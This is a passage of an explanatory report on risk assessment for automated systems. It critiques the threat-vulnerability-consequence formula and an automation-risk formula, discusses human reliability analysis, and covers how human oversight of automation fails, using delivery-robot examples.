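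An error like this can change decisions. Suppose another robot has a vulnerability of 0.5 and a loss of 60 at all hours, so its expected loss is 30. The robot that works day and night has an expected loss about 50% higher, but calculating it from averages gives only 27.5, which makes that robot look like the safer of the two. The averages also give poor guidance on what to fix. Cutting vulnerability by 0.1 reduces expected loss by 0.5 if the improvement applies by day and by 5 if it applies by night, but the averages give 2.75 in both cases.

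The assessor can get the right answer either by multiplying within each condition and then averaging, or by defining C carefully. Of 100 daytime incidents and 100 at night, 10 and 90 respectively cause harm. Their losses total 9,100, so the average loss per harmful incident is 91, not 55. Multiplying this by 0.5, the share of all incidents that cause harm, gives 45.5. This works because 91 is a conditional average, which the last term in Comert and colleagues' formula requires. But finding that average requires looking at day and night separately first.

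Automated machines often change mode as well as surroundings. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) gives the example of an airbag that inflates without cause. In manual mode, this shocks and distracts the driver, who may lose control of the car, while in autonomous mode only the shock matters. Gleirscher therefore separates the driving process into situations and assesses the hazards in each. This can require many assessments, since ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and Gleirscher expects that a robot would need to reassess some situations while it is running. Formulas that add a factor for the level of automation have the same difficulty, because more automation can also change vulnerability and consequence.

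### Attackers who choose

Darkness raised both factors in the example without anyone intending it. An attacker creates such links on purpose. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this part of a wider case against the threat formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, starts from RAMCAP and makes several criticisms:

- The formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its factors.
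- The risks it gives for separate targets do not add up properly to a total.
- Its scores cannot show how best to divide a limited budget for protection.
- The numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous.
- A direct estimate of what an intelligent opponent will do can mislead, because opponents adapt to what they learn.

The last point had a precedent in nuclear safety. Norman Rasmussen, who led a major study of reactor accidents in the 1970s, warned that the study's assumption that failures are random was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council quotes the warning in its review.

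If attackers look for the easiest target, threat (T) depends on vulnerability (V). A robot with a weak lock is more likely to attract a thief and more likely to lose its cargo when a thief tries. An assessor who estimates the number of attempts from the whole fleet but the success rate from each lock will understate the risk to the robot with the weakest lock.

Timing has a similar effect. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the probability of success reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often. The probability of success "given that it occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. A thief might watch the delivery robots for a week and strike only when the operator has a queue of help requests. Testing the alarm at random times would then underestimate V.

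Attackers can also respond to the risk assessment itself. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and chooses the middle one, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. In another example, the attacker tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would correctly predict the target.

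Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The defender can either focus on one attack, reducing the deaths it would cause to 100,000, or prepare less thoroughly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

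A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, since it is more likely to succeed, and recommends defending B heavily. This would save an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), against 480,000 for defending both targets lightly. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would succeed. The attacker then chooses B if it would, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise attacks A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending B heavily still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but defending both lightly now saves 576,000, made up of 480,000 from B and 96,000 (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) from A.

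The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were sound, given what the defender knew. The recommendation was wrong because the attacker would know more by the time of the attack. If the research could shift the estimates only slightly, so that B always looked better than A, concentrating on B would be right.

Cox's alternative is a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Brown and Cox also suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Both approaches still require assumptions about the attacker's aims and resources, but they make those assumptions visible.

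### Multiplying scores that only rank

Many assessment teams have no figures for the probabilities and losses used in the calculations so far, so they score each factor, perhaps from 1 for "low" to 3 for "high", and multiply the scores. These scores are ordinal, meaning that they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. A consequence scored 3 is worse than one scored 1, but not necessarily three times as bad.

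Multiplying ordinal scores can produce a ranking that depends on the numbers chosen to label the levels. Suppose weakness X scores 2 for vulnerability and 2 for consequence, while weakness Y scores 1 and 3. X ranks first, by 4 to 3. If the team relabels the same three consequence levels 1, 10 and 100, keeping their order, X scores 20 and Y scores 100. Y now ranks first, although neither the robot nor the evidence has changed.

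If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, the team can combine the scores meaningfully by adding them, not multiplying them. For example, scores of 2 and 3 stand for 10² and 10³, whose product is 10⁵, so the combined score is 5 rather than 6.

Grids that combine verbal categories have a similar weakness. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example, from an article by Cox and others, about two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the second is rated high. But the first spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much fuel as the second.

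Reporting a score to several decimal places can hide uncertainty about what it measures and how accurate it is. The National Research Council committee examined a method in which experts scored fences, gates, parking and other protections, then combined the scores into a regional index using a weighted average. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the method's users presented as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether the decrease referred to expected deaths, expected costs or something else. It also pointed out that if the index values were accurate only to within 20 percent, the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

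Vulnerability is often the hardest factor to assess, and an agency under pressure may leave it out. According to the same review, FEMA set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant when it calculated risk for its grants, partly because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. A city that halved its vulnerability would therefore have kept the same score. Most of the programmes weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and population dominated the consequence term. The committee concluded that the formula roughly amounted to using population as a stand-in for risk.

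### What the formula's defenders can reply

One defence of the formula is that a team can use it as a checklist, to remember that a weakness matters only if someone might exploit it and something of value is at stake. The National Research Council takes roughly this view. It found the product inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, but recommended that the department keep the general framework, in which risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while "fully appreciating the complexity" of each term. Hendrycks and Mazeika take a similar position by treating the "×" as notional. This is a good reason to use the formula to organise a discussion, but it does not justify ranking risks by their products.

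The other defence is that the product follows from the rules of probability. If T is the probability of an attack, V the probability of success given an attack, and C the average loss given success, their product equals the expected loss. Correlation does not invalidate this result, because the conditional definitions of V and C already account for it, as the figure of 91 did in the day-and-night example. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007) take a related approach in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*. They call the traditional product notional and derive a similar formula in which each parameter has a clear meaning.

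In a passage of *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argue that conditioning probabilities on current knowledge is fundamentally no different for terrorism than for natural hazards or engineered systems. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have.

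The mathematical defence answers the complaint about averages, and the National Research Council accepts that suitable conditional distributions could still be multiplied. But it does not let an analyst predict the effect of a change. Suppose the delivery company fits a better lock that halves V from 0.5 to 0.25. If thieves still make six attempts a year, the expected loss falls from 6,000 euros to 3,000. If they hear about the lock and give up, it falls further. If they switch to the company's other robots, which have the old lock, the company may save very little. The identity holds before and after the change, but the values after it cannot be calculated from the earlier ones alone.

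Such feedback can occur without an adversary. The National Research Council notes in its flood analysis that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so a measure that lowers vulnerability can raise consequence. Pedestrians who learn that delivery robots always stop might step in front of them more often, which would raise exposure.

Brown and Cox conclude that analysts should abandon the threat formula, which they say has never been shown to do better than random. Their invented examples disprove the claim that the formula works in general, since one counterexample is enough, but don't show how often it misleads in practice. Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts' forecasts of political and military actions were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a good reason to distrust estimates of T for rare attacks by states or terrorist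 groups. It is weaker evidence against estimates for grocery thieves, because a company can count their attempts and estimate T from those counts, at least until the thieves' habits change.

Brown and Cox accept conventional probabilistic methods for hazards that do not respond to the defender. Glare is one such hazard, because its occurrence does not depend on how vulnerable a robot's camera is. An assessor can reasonably multiply the probabilities and losses for glare if the calculation treats different times of day and kinds of weather separately.

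Even then, the product is only an average. In a paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell calls expected value an insufficient definition of risk because some decision makers give extra weight to large losses. She describes risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels. In the day-and-night example, an incident has a 45% chance of costing 100, a 5% chance of costing 10 and a 50% chance of costing nothing, which gives an expected loss of 45.5. A 0.1% chance of losing 45,500 has the same expected loss. A company could pay for the first incident out of its repair budget, but the second loss might put it out of business.

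## How automation and oversight change the chance that a failure causes harm

A company that wants its delivery robots to hurt fewer people can make them fail less often, or it can make sure that fewer of their failures reach anyone. The second option depends on how much the robots do without asking and how easily someone can stop them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give it a separate term in their formula for the expected loss from each decision a system makes:

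E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the loss, and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the loss when harm occurs.

The middle term is the system's vulnerability to its own failures. Like vulnerability in Aven's work, it is conditional on an event, which here is the failure. The product has the same form as Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations spend too much on improving their models, which lowers P(F), and too little on oversight, which lowers the middle term.

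### The derivation and its assumptions

The derivation starts by splitting the expected loss into cases with and without harm:

E[loss] = P(H) × E[loss | H] + P(no H) × E[loss | no H]

If there is no loss without harm, the second part is zero and the expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. Harm can in turn follow a failure or occur without one:

P(H) = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) + P(no F | A) × P(H | no F, A)

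Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when the system fails and acts on the failure, so the second part is again zero. They also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, so P(F | A) = P(F). Substituting the result into the first equation gives their formula.

Using the formula to compare two levels of automation also requires assuming that the average loss is the same at both. Srivastava and Sah list this as an open question. They also point out that when a system takes a series of actions, a failure can compound before anyone detects it, which would raise the average loss.

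The assumption about failure rates is reasonable when one team builds the model and another decides how to deploy it. It does not hold if a company tests its most automated systems more thoroughly, or if those systems handle more cases and therefore more unusual ones.

A second theorem in the paper equates the middle term with the probability that the system carries out a failed output. This is convenient because engineers can measure how fast a stop command works, how often people manage to override the machine and how soon they notice a failure. But the theorem holds only if every failed output that the system carries out causes harm, which is too strict an assumption for most machines that move in public. A delivery robot that misjudges a gap in traffic will often get across safely because the road is empty or a driver brakes.

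Without that condition, the middle term has two factors. With U for "the system carries out the failed output":

P(H | F, A) = P(U | F, A) × P(H | U, F, A)

Oversight mainly changes the first factor. The second depends on such things as the robot's speed and the traffic.

### Three dimensions of automation

Srivastava and Sah build A from three scores:

- Decision authority is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's choice and 1 if the system decides.
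- Override runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people have less ability to override the system.
- Detection also runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when failures take longer to detect.

A is the largest of the three scores, on the reasoning that a single weak point can be enough to let a failure through. If an operator approves each crossing (0.5) and can easily stop the robot (0.2) but finds out about failures late (0.8), A is 0.8. The result depends heavily on this rule, since the alternatives the paper mentions, the mean and the product, would give 0.5 and 0.08.

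Setting A to the maximum score works badly for autonomous systems. If the robot decides when to cross, its decision score is 1, so A is 1 however good the oversight is, even if the company installs instant alerts and a reliable stop button. An assessor could still estimate P(H | F, A) directly from the alerts and the stop button, but then A would add very little to the estimate.

### The Knight Capital case

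Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with the US trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, the firm deployed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted it. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired Knight.

They set A at about 0.9 and the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, and write:

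$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

The paper solves for P(F), gets about 0.98, and concludes that the deployment was almost certain to fail. It then calculates what the expected loss would have been with more oversight or better testing.

| | P(F) | P(H \| F, A) | Exposure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.98 | 0.9 | $500 million | $440 million |
| More oversight (A = 0.3) | 0.98 | 0.15 | $500 million | about $74 million |
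| Better testing | 0.1 | 0.9 | $500 million | $45 million |

The calculation uses the value of A where the formula requires P(H | F, A). A is a position on a scale of automation, and the framework does not set the probability of harm equal to it. The paper's other worked example, an automated system for approving credit, pairs an A of 0.9 with a probability of harm of 0.85. Using 0.85 in the Knight equation gives a P(F) of 440 / 425, or about 1.04, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

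It also bases a probability on one event. The left side of the equation should be an average over many deployments, but $440 million is what Knight lost on one day. The loss that day could have been the same even if only one such deployment in a thousand went wrong. A single disaster shows that a failure was possible but gives almost no information about how often it would happen, especially when the case was chosen because it was a disaster.

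The figure of 0.98 also depends on the exposure. The formula requires the average loss when harm occurs, not the maximum. With a maximum of $600 million, the same method would have given a P(F) of 0.81.

The values of A do not follow from the paper's definitions either. Srivastava and Sah describe Knight's order execution as fully autonomous, so A should be 1. The version with more oversight requires human approval for unusual orders, so its A should be at least 0.5, not 0.3.

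The reductions in the table are therefore only as reliable as the assumed inputs of 0.15 and 0.1, and the paper has no data for either. The oversight example also wrongly treats the benefit as a lower chance of harm. It gives Knight a switch that halts trading after five minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, Knight would still have lost about $49 million by then, so the switch would mostly have reduced the severity of the harm, which the calculation holds fixed at $500 million.

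In the Knight case, using oversight to lower P(H | F, A) by one percentage point would cut the expected loss by $4.9 million (0.01 × 0.98 × $500 million). Using testing to lower P(F) by one percentage point would cut it by $4.5 million (0.01 × 0.9 × $500 million). These benefits are nearly equal, so the better investment depends on what each measure costs. The paper suggests $1–5 million a year for oversight but gives no cost for testing, so the case does not show that Knight should have favoured oversight.

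Srivastava and Sah also claim more generally that oversight is a better investment when the middle term is high. But when terms are multiplied, a high middle term directly increases the value of preventing failures. Their claim could still hold if a high middle term usually means that a company has done little about oversight, so that the first improvements are cheap.

### What a real test would need

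Srivastava and Sah leave validating the framework on incident data to future work. They estimate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, to reliably detect a threefold difference in harm. Experts would have to rate the automation in each case. Most collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, do not record how automated the system was when it failed.

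Calculating an incident rate requires the number of deployments in which nothing went wrong as well as the number of incidents. To separate the probability of failure, P(F), from the probability that a failure causes harm, researchers would also need records of failures that someone caught before they did harm. Aviation has a confidential reporting system for these near misses, while medical AI and content moderation have less standardised systems.

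Organisations that automate heavily may also differ in other ways, such as their appetite for risk. To separate the effect of human review from these differences, one proposal is to compare transactions just above and just below the value at which rules require review. These cases should be much alike except for the review, so a difference in harm between them would be good evidence of the review's effect.

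The testing problem could affect the Knight case too. Srivastava and Sah concede that the high level of automation may have discouraged careful testing before deployment. If so, automation raised both P(F) and the middle term, and the formula cannot show how much each increase contributed to the harm.

### A road crossing with an operator

The formula is easier to use when its inputs are probabilities from the start. Suppose the delivery company assigns an operator to watch every crossing and stop the robot if it makes a mistake. In this invented example, the robot misjudges one crossing in a thousand, every mistake the operator misses causes harm, and the average loss is $10,000.

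If the operator misses 20% of failures, the expected loss per crossing is:

0.001 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $2

If the operator misses 50%, it is:

0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5

The expected loss over the 200 crossings in a shift is $400 or $1,000, with the same robot in both cases. Without an operator, it would be $10 per crossing, or $2,000 per shift.

So far, harm has required a machine failure. But an operator who misreads the video can also stop a robot that is working properly. If it is already in the road, a driver may swerve to avoid it or a cyclist may run into it. Suppose this causes harm in 0.0003 of the crossings in which the robot has not failed, with the same average loss. The addition is:

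0.999 × 0.0003 × $10,000 ≈ $3

| | Missed failures | Wrong stops | Expected loss per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Operator misses 50% | $5 | $3 | $8 |
| Operator misses 20% | $2 | $3 | $5 |

The better operator still reduces the expected loss, but by $5 per crossing rather than the $8 that the original formula gives. Wrong stops now cost more than missed failures.

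The operator becomes less useful as the robot improves. If the robot misjudges only one crossing in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 without an operator and $3.20 with the better one. If it fails less often than about once in 2,700 crossings, the operator causes more harm than they prevent, assuming they keep making wrong stops at the same rate.

The company can't solve this by telling operators to stop the robot at the slightest doubt. If they then missed only 10% of failures but made twice as many harmful stops, the expected loss would rise from $5 to $7. Changing what the stop command does might work better. For example, a robot halfway across the road could continue to the nearest kerb instead of halting among the cars.

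The paper's credit example also leaves out the cost of the sound applications that reviewers will mistakenly turn down. A lender receives 1,000 applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures cause harm, for a monthly loss of $1,275,000. With more review, 15% do, for a loss of $225,000. Srivastava and Sah subtract the $100,000 cost of the review from the difference and arrive at a net benefit of $950,000 a month.

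### Adding people to the hazard matrix

For a real robot, the company would have to estimate how often the operator misses a failure. Kaber and Zahabi (2016), in *An Enhanced Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method*, extend an existing worksheet method called system hazard analysis, which covers hazards that arise when components interact. It rates each hazard on a US military grid with five levels of frequency and four of severity. The resulting risk index runs from 1, the worst, to 20, the best. Their version adds the reliability of the people and the automation:

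1. List the possible mishaps and, for each, the hazards, causes, types of human error and effects.
2. Rate frequency and severity, and read the initial index from the grid.
3. Propose safeguards.
4. Estimate the person's reliability from validated measures of mental and physical performance, and the automation's reliability from earlier missions or the manufacturer's tests.
5. Decide whether person and machine work in series or in parallel, and combine their reliabilities.
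6. Multiply the index by the combined reliability to get a risk-reliability score, and then assign a final index.

When the operator and the robot are in series, both have to work. If an operator steers the robot by hand, the operator has to choose the right path and the robot has to follow it. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.999, the standard formula gives a combined reliability of 0.8 × 0.999 = 0.799. When they are in parallel, only one has to work, as when the operator can catch the robot's mistakes. The combined reliability is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.001) = 0.9998, which matches the $2 loss in the crossing example.

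The parallel formula assumes that the robot and the operator fail independently, but they may not. The operator looks through the robot's cameras, so low sun that hides a cyclist from the robot can also hide the cyclist from the operator.

Kaber and Zahabi express the categories as fuzzy sets, so a value can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. On the risk index, membership in "unacceptable" is full at 1 and falls to zero at 6, while "undesirable" runs from 5 to 10 and peaks at 7.5. A cautious assessor would treat a value between 5 and 6 as unacceptable, and a bolder one would treat it as undesirable. This overlap suits subjective ratings better than a sharp line, which would suggest more precision than they have. However, the 20 cells of the grid have whole-number values, and no whole number has partial membership in two categories. The overlap therefore matters only once the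 index has been adjusted for reliability, and the paper does not define categories for the adjusted scores.

Reliability also has fuzzy classes, based on an older scheme in which values up to 0.6 are low, up to 0.8 are medium, and above 0.8 are high. These classes are very coarse for a road crossing, because a combined reliability of 0.85 counts as high but would mean 15 failures in every 100 crossings.

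The paper's numerical example is a frequent hazard with catastrophic effects, which has an index of 1. A combined reliability of 0.95 lowers the score to 0.95. Lower scores are worse, so the adjustment goes in the right direction, but it is far too small. Kaber and Zahabi take the probability of a loss, given exposure to the hazard, to be 1 minus the reliability. If reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.90, that probability doubles from 5% to 10%, while the score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. A company that relied on the score would therefore greatly underestimate the increase in its losses.

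Kaber and Zahabi compare their method with a human-factors version of failure mode and effects analysis designed for aerospace. Their method covers all 15 items in the comparison, and the older method covers nine. The six extra items include automation reliability and the choice between series and parallel. They conclude that their method gives comparable, if not more detailed, results. But the items are the columns of their own worksheet, so their method was almost certain to cover them all. The comparison shows what each method records, but not which one finds more hazards or estimates risk more accurately. They acknowledge that the method still needs validation in real applications and offers no structured way to choose safeguards based on a score.

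### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make an error in a particular task. The best-known early method is Swain and Guttmann's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* describes THERP as combining an analysis of the task with error probabilities and performance-shaping factors. These factors are conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as time pressure, fatigue or a confusing display.

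In a simple calculation of this kind, the analyst starts with an error probability for good conditions and multiplies it by a number for each factor. Suppose an operator with plenty of time and a clear view misses 2% of failures. If time pressure makes a miss five times as likely and a poor display doubles that, the chance of a miss is 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.2, the 20% in the crossing example. The analyst can also use the calculation to find what to fix, since a better display would halve the figure. The main weakness of this method is the source of the multipliers.

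In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) adapt factors from models of nuclear control-room crews to a car that drives itself under certain conditions but whose driver must take over when requested. They treat driver and car as a team and look for a machine counterpart to each human factor.

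| Factor | Driver | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How the driver divides attention between tasks and surroundings | How the design divides computing resources between tasks |
| Physical condition | Alertness, fatigue, impairment | State of the sensors, available energy, memory and processing capacity |
| Experience | Driving with and without automation | Training data, testing, breadth of the operational design domain |
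| Bias | Favouring information that fits a conclusion already reached | Skewed training data, limits of algorithms and sensors |

In the vulnerability-based assessment, stress is the only situational factor that applies to the driver alone. Time load applies to both the driver and the automation, and is the ratio of the time available for an action to the time the action takes. When this ratio is below 1, even an attentive driver cannot act in time, as with the late alert in the Tempe crash.

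Other factors concern the driver and car as a team, such as how well the driver understands their own role and whether the car communicates clearly. One of the harder factors is who has the final say. Drivers normally do, but it is less clear who should when the car detects that the driver is impaired.

The shared vocabulary helps analysts describe both sides of a handover in the same detail. However, the parallels are loose, and data on human attention may not apply to a computer's allocation of resources just because both are called "attention". The analysis is also entirely qualitative, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues call for systematic data collection to produce error probabilities.

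*Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to remote operators of driverless fleets, whose work is much closer to that of the delivery robots' operator. New factors include the number of vehicles per operator, delays in the data link and how often operators switch between tasks. Software updates may change what operators have to do, so an estimate of their reliability can become outdated even if the staff and the control room stay the same.

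### From factors to a probability

A Bayesian belief network can turn such factors into an estimated probability. It is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes one that relates human and system factors to how well drivers take over.

A small network for the delivery robot might contain only the queue of help requests. Suppose requests are waiting 25% of the time, and the operator misses 10% of failures when none are waiting and 50% when some are. Overall, the operator then misses (0.75 × 10%) + (0.25 × 50%) = 20% of failures.

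But the formula requires the miss rate at the moments when a robot fails. If low sun causes misjudgements and also makes other robots ask for help, failures will happen more often when the operator is busy. If half of them occur while requests are waiting, the operator misses 30%, and the expected loss from missed failures is $3 per crossing rather than $2. Measuring operators' average alertness would not show this increase.

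Simulator experiments can supply some of the data for a network. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 of 72 volunteers. Each drove four short scenarios in which the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The scenarios differed in whether a warning appeared and how heavy the traffic was. After each run, participants rated the system on a seven-point scale that combined trust, understanding and agreement with its decisions. The warning made more difference in light traffic, where the average rating was 4.96 with it and 3.89 without, than in heavy traffic, where the averages were 4.35 and 3.89. Over the whole session, the share of participants who agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%.

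These results show that warnings affect trust, one of the shaping factors, but not how likely a driver is to fail to take over. Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave the analysis of reaction times and crash rates to future work. Everyone in the experiment experienced the fault, so there was no comparison group without the fault to show whether trust might have changed merely from spending 90 minutes in a study. The related dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, describes its causal model of driver and car as experimentally validated, but the 2026 paper still lists building and validating the complete network as future work.

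Some studies do quantify human reliability. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* (2024) estimates it at 0.888 for the remote control of an autonomous ship, which implies an error probability of about 11%. There is no good reason to use that figure in the crossing formula, where it would give an expected loss of about $1.10 from missed failures. Controlling a ship is a different task from watching ten robots, and the estimate covers a whole operation rather than the probability of missing one particular kind of failure.

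The company would do better to measure its own operators. It could insert staged failures into the video during ordinary shifts and count how many the operators miss. If they missed 40 out of 200, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%, or $1.50 to $2.60 per crossing. It could also count wrong stops during the same shifts. The staged failures would have to be rare, though, because operators may watch more closely if they see a failure every hour than if they see one a month.

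## Finding vulnerabilities in the work shared by people and automation

Staged failures can show that an operator misses one robot mistake in five, but not why. The operator may have been watching another robot, trusted this one too much, misunderstood what it was doing, or seen the mistake but had no time to stop it. A louder alarm might help in the first case but would not help in the last. To lower the miss rate, an assessor has to look at how work passes between the person and the machine.

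### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. In what Bainbridge called the "classic" approach, the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, which leaves them with the hardest part of the job and very little practice at it. For example, someone who takes over a delivery robot twice a month has to work out how it handles a wet kerb while a van is waiting, which someone who steered the robots by hand all day would already know.

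Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, also use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and apply it to their own field. Human factors engineering relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation, each of which can backfire. For example, if a company adds an alarm after every missed failure, an operator may start silencing alarms out of habit.

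### Losing track of the machine

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For someone who oversees a machine, it includes the state of the machine as well as its surroundings. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) gives several reasons why people lose this awareness. They watch less closely when they trust the automation, the automation may remove feedback they used to get, and passively watching a task engages them less than doing it. An overseer who is "out of the loop" is slow to notice a problem, and then slow to understand it and take over.

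The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take control. Endsley calls this dilemma the automation conundrum and links it to design choices in an oversight model. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this model, situation awareness and workload influence how well people oversee a system, and people may pay less attention to information about the automation as it becomes more dependable.

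Early road tests in California illustrate how automation changes the driver's job. Endsley reports that Mercedes-Benz test cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements in 2017, while Waymo's averaged 5,596. A disengagement is a handover to the test driver, not a crash. A driver who takes over every 4.5 miles gets frequent practice and has good reason to watch the road. At Waymo's rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take over only about twice a year.

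More reliable automation can still reduce harm overall despite the conundrum, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose the delivery robot misjudges one crossing in 1,000 and the operator misses 20% of those errors, leaving two uncaught errors per 10,000 crossings. Engineers then make the robot ten times as reliable, and the operator, who now sees almost no errors, misses 80% of them. Uncaught errors fall to 0.8 per 10,000 crossings, but an assessor who assumed that the operator would still miss 20% would predict 0.2, a quarter of the true figure.

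### Believing the machine

People can also defer to a machine even when they have all the information they need. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation. The delivery robot's operator makes the first kind by ignoring a robot that has not asked for help, and the second by approving a crossing because the robot has marked it as clear.

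People can accept a system's errors even without fatigue or time pressure. In the UK Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Kahn and colleagues point out that those who relied on the system trusted it despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

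Knowing a system's limits does not fully protect users either. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails and calls, though he added that this was not a recommended use. A few weeks later, in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

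These cases show that overreliance can kill, but not how common it is, and they reveal little about remedies. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and the regulator opened another investigation four months later.

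Teaching people to distrust automation would be a poor remedy. Kahn and colleagues contrast two US military systems, the Army's Patriot, whose crews tended to trust the machine, and the Navy's AEGIS, whose crews tended to trust people. Both tendencies contributed to harm. Endsley instead proposes informed trust, which depends on the situation. The overseer needs to know whether the machine is working, getting good data and operating within its programmed limits, and whether its actions will achieve the intended goal. A robot's screen that displays only "clear" provides none of this information.

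### Modes, skills and the moment of handover

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the machine were in one mode while it is in another, as happened near Amsterdam, where one throttle message stood for two behaviours. The forward key on the delivery operator's console, for example, might approve the robot's own route in one mode and drive the robot directly in the other. An operator who mistakes the mode may press the key to approve a route and instead drive the robot into traffic, even if the robot, the key and the operator's eyesight are all working properly.

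Lost skill is harder to notice because it has no effect until someone needs the skill. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators did better at demanding oversight tasks because they had learned which alarms to deal with first. The first remote operators can draw on their experience of controlling ships or vehicles directly, but their successors may only have experience of watching screens.

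A late handover leaves even a skilled, attentive person too little time. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. If the delivery operator needed as long, the robot would travel about 38 metres at walking pace before the operator was ready. An ordinary street is perhaps eight metres wide, so the robot would have crossed it, or been hit, long before then. The estimate comes from cars, and operators who switch between robots all day may be faster, but they would have to be several times faster to affect a crossing already under way.

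Responsibility without the means to act often combines several of these weaknesses. Saghafian and colleagues say an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene. An operator whose video feed has frozen still has a working stop button but doesn't know when to press it, while one with a clear picture but a slow data link can see an accident coming and be unable to prevent it. In both cases, the company can name a person who was in charge. Saghafian and colleagues warn that responsibility tends to stay with the operator even as the operator's involvement and understanding shrink. They base this warning on 12 articles that mention oversight, not on a comparison of systems, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

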